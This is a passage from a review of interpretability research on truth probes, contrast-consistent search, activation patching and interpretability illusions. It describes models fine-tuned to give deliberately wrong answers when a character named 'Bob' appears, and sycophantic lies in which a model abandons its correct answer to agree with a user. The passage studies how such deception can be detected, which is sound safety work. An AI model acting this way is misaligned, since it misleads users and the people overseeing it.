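so a linear probe can calculate the XOR from these three, even though the model never computes it. A model has no similar use for "Alice and not". Marks thought that many other features, each slightly related to that combination, might together provide the missing piece, but found it surprising that this would give nearly perfect accuracy.

Shah thought some XORs might be useful in themselves. The word "not" reverses the truth of a statement, for example, so a model might routinely combine it with other features. Other commenters suggested that early layers compute many combinations that later layers might use, or that a model computes each feature slightly differently when another feature is present. A probe could use that small difference to detect the XOR.

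These explanations also have to account for probes that work on new data. Marks found that a probe for truth trained on the "Alice" statements worked well on the "Bob" statements, but one trained on statements without "not" worked less well on statements with it. Probes may generalize this way because models represent basic features more strongly than their XORs. In Marks's data, "Alice" and "not" were among the three directions of greatest variation, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth onwards.

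In the earlier calculation, suppose the model stores *a* as 2 or −2 but the XOR still as 1 or −1. A probe that weights the two directions in proportion to these sizes gives the training examples scores of 5 or −5. When *b* changes, the scores become 3 or −3, so the probe is less confident but still gets every answer right. Shah had suggested this explanation, which removes most of the conflict between the XOR result and the success of ordinary probes. Marks still worried that unrelated features could distort a probe even if they never varied in its training data.

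A toy network later showed how XORs can arise as a by-product. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with 1,000 neurons to compute AND for every pair of 100 inputs, only three of which were on at once. Every neuron ended up contributing to every answer. Each one gave every input one of two weights, roughly 0.1 or −0.25, apparently at random. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. With an offset of 0.05, and ignoring the other inputs, their outputs are:

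| Inputs that are on | Group A (0.1, 0.1) | Group B1 (0.1, −0.25) | Group B2 (−0.25, 0.1) | Group C (−0.25, −0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network calculates AND as 4 × (A + C − B1 − B2), which is 1 in the last row and 0 in the others. A linear probe can combine the same four groups to get any other function of the two inputs. The network never had to learn XOR, but a probe can get it from (B1 + B2 − 2C) ÷ 0.15, which is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise.

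An ordinary probe on this network also still works when the second input changes. Suppose we train it to detect the first input while the second is off, and weight each group by how much the first input changes its output (0.1 for A and B1, −0.05 for B2 and C). The probe's score is 0.03 when the first input is on and 0.005 when it is off. With the second input on, the scores are 0.025 and 0.0075, so a threshold halfway between the training scores still separates them.

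The circuit suggests one possible answer to Marks's puzzle, although Newgas built it to study a different question. This answer is close to the idea that features interfere with each other slightly, and it needs no special mechanism for XOR. But the circuit works only when few inputs are on at once, and nobody has shown that LLaMA-2-13B combines "Alice" and "not" in this way.

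## Whether later work on truth directions bore out the replies

Someone who defends CCS could be defending any of three claims, from weakest to strongest: that models have a truth direction, that researchers can find it without labels, and that it shows what the model itself knows rather than what a user or a character in the prompt believes. Burns's plan for supervising models that know more than people needs all three. Most later studies test only one or two of them, so a positive result about truth directions doesn't always support CCS.

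### Truth directions found with labels

Two months before the critique of CCS, Sam Marks and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes trained on true and false statements kept working when the topic or sentence structure changed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) points out that the statements were all factual claims and the probes read only particular layers. The probes also learned from labels, so they are evidence that truth directions exist but not that CCS finds them.

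Other probes had failed on negated statements. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained this with two directions instead of one. True and false statements separate along a general direction, however they are worded. They also separate along a polarity direction, but true and false statements switch sides on it when they contain "not". In the terms of Marks's later experiment, the polarity direction is an XOR of truth and "not".

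Suppose a model's activations take the value 1 or −1 along the general direction and 2 or −2 along the polarity direction. A probe trained only on plain statements, with weights proportional to these sizes, gives a true plain statement a score of 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. A true negated statement scores 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −3, so the probe classifies it as false. If the general direction is larger, the probe still classifies negated statements correctly, as in the earlier XOR calculation.

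Poulis and colleagues found both situations at different layers of one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, meaning they ranked almost every false sentence above almost every true one. By the middle layers they worked on both affirmative and negated sentences. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third, and after that the general direction accounted for the larger share. The need for two directions therefore seems limited to one stage of the model's processing.

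Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder without requiring more knowledge. To check that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany, the model needs only the locations of the cities, but it has to count. Probes for these statements, like probes for arithmetic, became accurate only in later layers. Probes carried over much less well once a task needed several steps. This helps to explain why Bao and colleagues found in 2025 that truth probes carried over well to simple logical variations on a statement but less well to the question-answering benchmarks MMLU and TriviaQA. Those benchmarks differ from simple statements in subject and clarity as well as difficulty, but Poulis and colleagues found that probes carried over less well even when the difficulty changed within one subject.

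Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried a wider range of subjects on Llama 3.3 70B. Their statements covered definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. The probes failed on two kinds of lie:

- **Sycophantic lies.** The model answered a science or maths question, then changed its answer after a user who claimed expertise gave a different one.
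- **Lies that break a role.** The prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement was the one that went against what the user expected.

Probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each kind, so a shared direction exists. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have many truth directions, some general and some tied to particular subjects. But they found the general direction only by including labelled examples of the lies that the narrower probes had missed, and someone worried about an unfamiliar kind of lie wouldn't have those examples.

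The model may not use the general direction much either. When Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along it, the model became slightly worse at preferring correct answers to incorrect ones. Steering along most of the narrower directions made it slightly better. The researchers suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

### Truth directions found without labels

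Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, had tested whether the CCS loss was necessary a month before the critique. They replaced it with one that pushes the two halves of each contrast pair apart along the probe's direction while keeping the point midway between them close to zero. They averaged the results over five datasets and several models:

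| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random directions | 63.9% |
| CCS | 71.1% |
| Top principal component | 73.1% |
| New loss | 75.6% |
| Probe trained with labels | 86.7% |

CCS covers less than a third of the distance between random directions and a probe trained with labels. Random directions score above 50% partly because the researchers use labels to decide which end means "true", so no direction can do worse than chance. Fry and colleagues also used labels to choose a setting in their own loss, which makes that loss's lead over the top principal component hard to interpret. They concluded that CCS succeeded because of the contrast pairs rather than its loss.

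*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) also finds a truth direction without CCS. In 14 small models, it takes the main direction of difference between closely matched true and false statements, and uses labels only to decide which end corresponds to true statements. This supports the claim that researchers can find truth without labels when the data are clean, but someone still has to write pairs that differ in little except their truth.

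A harder test needs a model that has the right answer but gives a different one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 datasets. Each one answers correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes systematic mistakes if it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, such as 41 + 25 = 76.

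The most demanding experiment trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob's. The score was the share of a gap that the probe recovered:

share = (AUROC − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe that has learned Bob's answers, about 0.53 on average. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, about 0.87. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 therefore recovers half the gap between them.

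| Method | Training questions | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs, with labels | Alice's easy ones | 0.75 |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones | 0.54 |
| Top principal component | Alice's easy ones | 0.54 |
| CCS | All of Alice's and Bob's | 0.15 |
| Top principal component | All of Alice's and Bob's | 0.36 |

CCS did fairly well when Mallen and colleagues trained it only on questions that the model answered truthfully. But choosing those questions is a kind of supervision, because somebody has to know when to trust the model. The inventors of CCS meant it to be used without that help, and it recovered very little when trained that way. This is one of the clearest results against the claim that CCS finds truth without labels.

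Results from the same models are more favorable to the claim that a probe can show what a model knows. Probes trained with labels on Alice's prompts mostly kept giving the correct answers on Bob's prompts, even though the models' own answers switched to Bob's, so the models evidently retain the right answer when they give a wrong one. When difficulty wasn't an issue, the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

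However, Alice is always right in these datasets, so a probe for the model's own knowledge and a probe for what Alice would say should get the same score. The sycophancy data of Ying and colleagues separate the two better, because the labels record whether the model abandoned its earlier answer for the user's. Ordinary truth probes couldn't detect this, but a probe trained on labelled examples could, so the information was in the activations even though nobody had found it without labels.

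### Normalising each cluster separately

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, July 2024) offered the most direct fix for the banana problem. It changed the step in which CCS subtracts the average activation of each kind of answer. The new method averages the two halves of each contrast pair and uses these averages to group similar prompts into clusters. It then subtracts the average for each kind of answer within each cluster, instead of across the whole dataset.

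To see why this should work, suppose an activation has three entries, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. They record whether the text ends in "Banana", whether the completed statement is correct, and whether "ends in Banana" XOR "contains False" is true.

| Last word | Right answer | "True" version | "False" version | Average of the pair | "True" version after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | True | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, ½, ½) | (0, ½, 0) |
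| Banana | False | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, ½, ½) | (0, −½, 0) |
| Shed | True | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, ½, ½) | (0, ½, 0) |
| Shed | False | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, ½, ½) | (0, −½, 0) |

The pair averages differ only in the first entry, so they cluster by last word, not by truth. In the banana cluster, the "True" versions average (1, ½, 1). Subtracting this average from them removes the XOR and leaves only the truth entry. The original method instead subtracts the average of all four "True" versions, (½, ½, ½), which leaves the XOR entry as large as the truth entry.

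Laurito and colleagues repeated the critics' experiments on other models. These are the accuracies on Mistral-7B, with the repaired version after the arrow:

| Prompt | CCS | Top principal component | Logistic regression, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word at the end | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.51 → 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion of the film | 0.56 → 0.77 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Common misconceptions, plain wording | 0.66 → 0.65 | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.81 |
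| Common misconceptions, answered by Professor Smith | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.79 → 0.79 | 0.81 |

The repair worked against random words and, for CCS, against Alice's opinion. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that it did not help with the wording of the question, and that it doesn't separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates. Logistic regression scored 0.81 with either wording, so the activations contained the information in both cases, and the unsupervised methods missed more of it when the wording was plain.

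Laurito and colleagues also found weaker effects than the critics had. In the critics' third experiment, Alice mislabelled texts about companies, and almost half the CCS probes matched her labels. Laurito and colleagues ran this experiment on three models and got high accuracy with or without the repair. The critics' clearest results came from Chinchilla, a much larger model, so both findings may be right. Still, anyone who cites the experiment as a general fact about CCS should mention that Laurito and colleagues did not reproduce it.

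The repair counts as "repair on known data" because Laurito and colleagues designed it for the critics' experiments and then tested it on versions of them. Outside researchers, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), tried it on Llama 3.1 8B in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the prompt also mentioned a professor's answer, which agreed with one of the two at random. Normalising the clusters separately did not appreciably improve either CCS or the top principal component.

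This is a narrow check, since it covers one dataset in an appendix. But the professor's opinion resembles Alice's, and the repair had raised the accuracy of CCS by 21 points on prompts that included hers. Perhaps the professor's answers, which were different numbers for different problems, didn't sort the prompts into clear clusters the way Alice's "positive" and "negative" had.

### Internal coherence maximization

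The best case for working without labels no longer depends on CCS or on a truth direction. In June 2025, Wen and colleagues, including Collin Burns and Sam Marks, introduced internal coherence maximization, a way for a model to label a dataset itself. The method searches for true and false labels that are logically consistent and mutually predictable, meaning that the model can predict each label from the others. For example, it can't label both "3 + 4 = 7" and "3 + 4 = 8" as true. According to Canavan and colleagues, models fine-tuned on these labels did as well as models fine-tuned on correct labels, at least for small training sets. CCS, by contrast, had on average fallen well short of probes trained with labels.

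Internal coherence maximization has stricter requirements than the CCS loss, but the critics' objection may still apply. If a professor's opinion appears in every prompt, labels that follow the professor could also be consistent and easy to predict from each other. The benchmarks on which the method did well mostly lacked such distractions, so Canavan and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, built datasets with three kinds of difficulty. They replaced internal coherence maximization with a method that needs less compute and that they describe as about equally accurate. In it, the model labels some examples, reads its own labels as worked examples, and labels again. They also tested CCS, the top principal component, and a probe trained on labelled easy questions.

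**Salient features.** A feature is salient if it stands out in the model's activations. With the professor's answer in the prompt, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation of one solution mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method tracked their political leaning instead. Only combinations of many principal components avoided this. When asked which comments from news sites were sexually explicit, all the methods except the stand-in for internal coherence maximization tracked toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better.

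CCS did unexpectedly well on unbalanced training sets in which every solution was incorrect. In such a set, every "Yes" version is false and every "No" version is true. In the toy model described at the start, the "Yes" versions would all be at −1 along the truth direction. Their average would also be −1, so subtracting it should leave nothing for CCS to find. Yet CCS and the top principal component did about as well as on balanced data, or better. The same reasoning applies when every solution is correct, and there both methods did much worse, as expected. Canavan and colleagues call the good result surprising and don't explain why the two cases differ.

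The balance of safe and malicious training examples mattered more in a realistic safety task, spotting malicious sequences of computer commands. When 99% or all of the examples were safe, no method trained on them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The probe trained instead on labelled easy questions reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 on the 8B model.

**Unanswerable questions.** The third dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this by how much of the variation in the scores came from the maths:

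relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores ÷ variance of all the scores

If both sets of scores have the same average, and the variances are 4 for maths and 1 for politics, the ratio is 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8. If the variances are equal, it is 0.5. Every method that used no labels for the task scored below 0.6, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. CCS partly separated the maths claims from the political ones.

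Canavan and colleagues had hoped to fix these problems by combining several predictors or adding labelled easy questions to the CCS loss, but both helped only sometimes. They acknowledge that they did not test consistency conditions more sophisticated than those of CCS and the stand-in, or any method that fine-tunes the model, which is how internal coherence maximization got its best results.

### How the forecasts fared

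| Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Critics: CCS won't directly help anyone carry out a plan for aligning AI (over 95%) | Check inconclusive |
| Critics: nor will other unsupervised methods based on consistency (70%) | Check inconclusive |
| Critics: later methods may avoid trivial distractions but will have similar problems | Forecast passed, for the methods tested so far |
| Burns: models will have only a few truth-like features | Check inconclusive |
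| Burns: future models will represent truths beyond human knowledge much as they do familiar ones, or people could easily make them do so (75–80%) | Forecast unchecked |

Farquhar and colleagues published their two probabilities on 18 December 2023. The evidence since then strongly favours the higher one. CCS usually did worse than probes trained with labels, did no better than the top principal component in most comparisons, and did badly when nobody had picked out the truthful examples for it. But the forecast has no end date, so it can never be fully confirmed, though one success could refute it.

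The critics' failure to define "directly helpful" matters more for the 70% forecast. If matching fine-tuning on correct labels counts as direct help with alignment, internal coherence maximization has already produced the outcome the critics thought unlikely. It has not done so if a method must also work where people can't check the answers. Nobody can score the forecast until both sides agree on what counts as help. Under a common penalty, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, the critics would get (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if no method helps and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if one does, while a 50% forecast would get 0.25 either way.

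Farquhar and colleagues made a more checkable forecast in their paper. They expected later methods to handle distractions such as "Banana" and "Shed" but to remain open to similar criticism. Both parts came true. The cluster repair largely fixed the random-word problem, but its designers reported that it couldn't separate a model's knowledge from a character's. The stand-in for internal coherence maximization, a later method that doesn't use contrast pairs, still followed political leaning when the task was to judge factual accuracy.

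Other people ran these checks, although one of them, Fabien Roger of Anthropic, had published his own doubts about CCS in 2023. The forecast's success carries some weight because Burns had expected the opposite, that extra unsupervised conditions would single out the model's own beliefs. However, "similar" is imprecise, and a future method could still break the pattern.

Burns's forecast of a few truth-like features, usually between two and eight, is hard to score because nobody has agreed how to count them. Ying and colleagues extracted five directions that worked for every kind of truth and lie they tried, nine more that worked for some kinds, and four for each kind separately. The total is well over eight but far below the 1,024 that Burns thought might still be manageable. However, several of the directions may carry the same information, and the researchers partly chose how many to extract.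 The total also leaves out the beliefs of political groups and famous people, which the critics had expected to make the number large.

The critics had also listed evidence that would change their minds, including signs that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from that of the characters it simulates. The sycophancy result comes closest to such evidence. In chat models, the direction for abandoning one's own answer was further from the other truth directions than it was in the same models before chat training. But the result concerns a user's opinion, not a simulated character's, and the researchers needed labels to find the direction.

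Burns's other forecast has not been checked, because all these studies used questions whose answers people already knew. The closest evidence is mixed. Mallen and colleagues found that probes trained on easy questions often worked on hard ones, while Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions became unreliable when the model had to work an answer out. A proper test would need statements that a model can judge but people can't, and a way to establish the answers afterwards.

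## Interpretability illusions and the replies to them

An interpretability illusion is an explanation that looks well supported but doesn't describe what the model does. For example, a direction in a model's activations that seems to track what the model believes may instead track what a character in the prompt would say. Researchers try to rule out such mistakes by changing the activations and observing the effect on the output, instead of only reading the activations. In November 2023, Makelov and colleagues showed that these experiments can mislead too. The inventors of the method they criticised replied two months later.

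### One neuron with several meanings

The term became familiar through earlier work on BERT, a Google language model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of single neurons by collecting the sentences that activated each one most. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from Quora were questions about what songs meant, those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described someone taking out an object, such as a walkie-talkie.

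Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and that similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction will therefore resemble each other, whether or not the model uses that direction.

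They advised researchers to test every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) responds to this advice by checking that each neuron's top prompts came from at least two parts of a varied text collection. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur. Even a pattern that holds on every dataset doesn't show that the model uses the neuron that way, so researchers turned to interventions.

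### Patching a component or a direction

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". We run the first prompt and store the activation of one component, such as a layer. We then run the second prompt, replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

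Subspace patching copies only part of the activation. In the simplest case, this part is the activation's position along one direction *v* of length 1:

patched activation = *b* + (*a* · *v* − *b* · *v*) *v*

Here *a* is the stored activation and *b* is the one being patched. The patch changes *b* only along *v*.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the direction *v*. Researchers first propose a simple algorithm the model might use, with a variable such as "which name came first". Training then adjusts *v* so that patching along it changes the output the way changing the variable would. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of patches after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

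### How a patch can work for the wrong reason

Makelov and colleagues explain the problem with a tiny network that outputs whatever number it receives. For an input *x*, its three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The first unit copies the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output.

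Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5. The third unit stays at 1, so we can follow the patch in two dimensions:

| What we patch | First two units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The first unit | (5, 0) | 1 |
| The second unit | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both units completely | (5, 0) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between them, (1, 1) ÷ √2 | (3, 2) | 5 |

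In the last row, the two runs' positions along the direction are 5/√2 and 1/√2. Multiplying their difference, 4/√2, by the direction gives a shift of (2, 2). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. The disconnected unit supplied the difference between the inputs, and the dormant unit turned it into a change in the output. From the output alone, we would conclude that this direction carries the input through the network, although the dormant unit is never active in normal use.

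### Experiments on GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, which had to complete texts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier researchers had found that some attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to pick the other name. The layer 8 MLP, a block between these two groups of heads that processes each token separately, had seemed to contribute very little.

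They used DAS to learn one direction in this MLP's activations and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. To test for a dormant pathway, they removed the part of each direction that couldn't affect later computation and patched again. The right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by an average of 3.5, and they measured the percentage by which each patch reduced this gap. A reduction of 100% makes the two names equally likely.

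| What they patched | Fall in the gap | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction behaved like the one in the toy network. It had a large effect on the gap, but most of this effect depended on a part of the direction that doesn't affect the model's output, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect doesn't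 depend on anything the layer learned.

The residual-stream direction passed the test. It was also close to the direction that most affects the later heads' choice between the names, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues therefore still recommended using DAS, but on the residual stream and with other checks on its results.

In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues patched single directions in the MLP layers of the larger GPT-2 XL to make it give the wrong fact, such as "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. The patches often succeeded, but not when their disconnected parts were removed. This helps explain why other researchers had found that ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to one layer's weights, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely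 imitate ROME's edits by changing activations along one direction, and the imitation relied on a disconnected part. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

They also forecast that they would find such misleading directions in most MLP layers between two components that pass information through the residual stream, and that patches to the residual stream itself would be less prone to the problem.

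### The reply from the inventors of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accepted the main data in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. When they repeated the name experiment, DAS changed about 4% of the answers through the MLP and 70% through the residual stream. They also agreed that directions like the one in the MLP "will be common", so if later work confirms Makelov and colleagues' first forecast, that won't favour either side.

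They rejected the word "illusion" and argued that these directions are facts about the geometry of activations. Activations vary in many ways that don't affect the next layer, so even a direction the model really uses will usually have a disconnected part. Their example was the third unit of the toy network, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). It splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect because 2 × −0.4 + 0.8 = 0, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so a direction the model really uses seems to fail the test.

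That result depends on the length of the second part, which is only about 0.45. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and stretching the part to that length brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues mistakenly write in a footnote that stretching would make the result worse. Their broader point about the toy network still holds, because the misleading direction also gives 5 when we treat it the same way. With a single output, the test can't distinguish the two. It could in GPT-2, where the MLP direction failed and the residual-stream direction passed.

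This part of the reply is a reinterpretation, because Wu and colleagues don't say what result would justify the word "illusion". It also leaves two of the original arguments largely unanswered: that random weights work as well, and that all these layers are unlikely to contain useful directions whose effects happen to cancel out.

Their next objection was that changing 4% of answers is "a failure to find any relevant structure" in a model that gets 91.6% right. They added that the logit gap can mislead. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so three shifts of nearly 50% would together change the answer. The objection also reinterprets the finding, and it partly supports the critics. If the MLP contains no relevant structure,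 something else must explain why patching one direction nearly halved the gap, and a dormant pathway would explain it.

The reply's clearest forecast concerned the experiment on facts. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues objected that such a direction can simply learn to return the other prompt's answer, and forecast that it "would likely not generalize" to other facts. The verdict is "forecast unchecked". Even if the forecast proved correct, it would be weak evidence for the reply, because a direction that works through a dormant pathway and was trained on one pair wouldn't be expected to work on others either.

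Wu and colleagues also defended DAS by using it to trace where GPT-2 works out the names' positions. DAS changed about 11% of answers before layer 8 and 69% after it. Most of the increase came from the attention heads, though no single head was enough. This agrees with earlier research on the task, so it shows that DAS can recover a known mechanism, but it isn't a forecast. Wu and colleagues also wrote that a score of 100% would make the proposed algorithm a faithful explanation of how the network behaves under the interventions tested.

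The two sides cooperated more than the titles suggest. Geiger helped write parts of the original paper and became a co-author of its 2024 conference version, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda commented on a draft of the reply.

### Mappings flexible enough to fit anything

Ordinary DAS only rotates the activations, which means choosing new axes for them. Researchers could instead transform the activations with a more flexible mapping, patch one of the new coordinates, and reverse the transformation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with no limit on the mapping, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, which lets a flexible enough mapping work like a lookup table and assign each activation whatever value the algorithm requires.

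They confirmed this on the same kind of name task, where their mappings scored 100% on language models with random weights. A perfect score therefore isn't enough to show that a network uses an algorithm. But the result doesn't settle the earlier dispute, because the proof doesn't apply to linear mappings, which both sides had used.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, used a method closer to the original. Their mapping rotates the activations and then applies a linear transformation to only two of the new coordinates. They trained it to find a rule that no competent model should follow, in which a man takes a singular verb and a woman takes a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". On held-out sentences, patching made Pythia-1B much more likely to use the verb the rule required.

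The mapping had connected two unrelated directions, one that separates men from women and one that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Unlike the first two units in the toy network, both directions may be active in normal use, for instance when the model chooses between "he" and "she" or between "is" and "are". Makelov and colleagues' misleading directions are a special case of such a connection.

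The same kind of mapping also seemed to find where Llama 3.1 8B stores the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Patching could change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But deleting the two coordinates lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needed them, but not proof, because later layers can sometimes make up for a deletion.

These results favour the critics. Wu and colleagues had argued that success on new examples would be evidence of a more interesting algorithm, but the gender rule succeeded on new examples even though the model doesn't follow it. The evidence against ordinary DAS is weaker, since rotations alone had much less effect on the verbs and couldn't find the carried 1. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can produce the same problem, but only under stricter conditions. Neither side had forecast any of these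 results.

### Activations outside their normal range

In the toy network, the patch moved the second unit to a value it never has in normal use. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that patching and DAS often push activations outside their natural distribution. Sometimes this is harmless because the change doesn't affect later layers, as Wu and colleagues would expect. In other cases it can activate hidden pathways, as Makelov and colleagues had warned. Christopher Potts co-wrote both this study and the 2024 reply.

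In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters to find out which interventions rely on them. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so they didn't change the models' answers. After a successful patch, they could switch the pathways off and see how much of the effect disappeared.

In one task, models had to choose "he" or "she" after sentences such as "The king from Paris said that". When DAS trained on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of its successes on this task got more than half their effect from those pathways. The share was much lower for a subtler kind that kept every neuron within its normal range. On a verb-agreement task, the share varied from almost none in GPT-2 to 76% in the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B. These results favour the critics because they show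 that DAS often uses a hidden pathway when one is easier to exploit than the model's own mechanism.

Results on the unmodified models favour the reply. Liu and Chen forced later neurons back into their normal ranges and checked whether the intervention still worked. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside those ranges. They then prevented DAS from using its best direction and the main direction of variation. In Pythia-6.9B, it still succeeded 2,232 times, and none of these successes looked suspect. The most likely explanation is that the model spreads real information over many directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 such successes on verb agreement looked suspect.

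The check caught 80–94% of the visible cases among the planted pathways but at most 2.6% of the subtle ones, and it doesn't cover pathways that run through attention. It also examined patches to the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had expected fewer problems, but not patches to MLP activations. Nobody has applied it to both kinds of patch, so the verdict on their second forecast is "check inconclusive". Neither side had predicted how often suspect cases would occur in unmodified models.

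Liu and Chen also tried to fix this on GPT-2 by penalising DAS for causing unusual activity in later layers. On the pronoun task, the penalty cut the share of successes that depended on the visible pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while DAS still succeeded 87–89% of the time. The penalty didn't help when DAS had to avoid the model's real mechanism, since almost all the remaining successes still used the planted pathways.

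### When a part has more effect than the whole

Patching a learned direction often changes the output more than patching the entire activation that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of parts at right angles to each other approximately add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. In the toy network, patching along the halfway direction raises the output by 4 and patching along the direction at right angles to it, (1, −1) ÷ √2, lowers it by 4, so replacing both units leaves the output unchanged.

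Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess effect to how researchers train DAS. The usual objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so training favours directions that don't transfer the parts opposing the effect. On film reviews, a direction learned in Qwen2.5-0.5B changed the output three times as much as replacing the whole input did. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared.

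This supports the critics' warning that a large effect isn't good evidence that a direction carries a concept. But it also means an excess doesn't prove a direction is an illusion. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated closed 140.7% of the gap, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream. The MLP direction is more suspicious because patching the whole MLP activation produced none of the intended effect.

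## Null results in debate and in reading a model's reasoning

People who can't interpret a model's activations can still read what it writes. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks one. Supervisors can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Both methods have had negative results.

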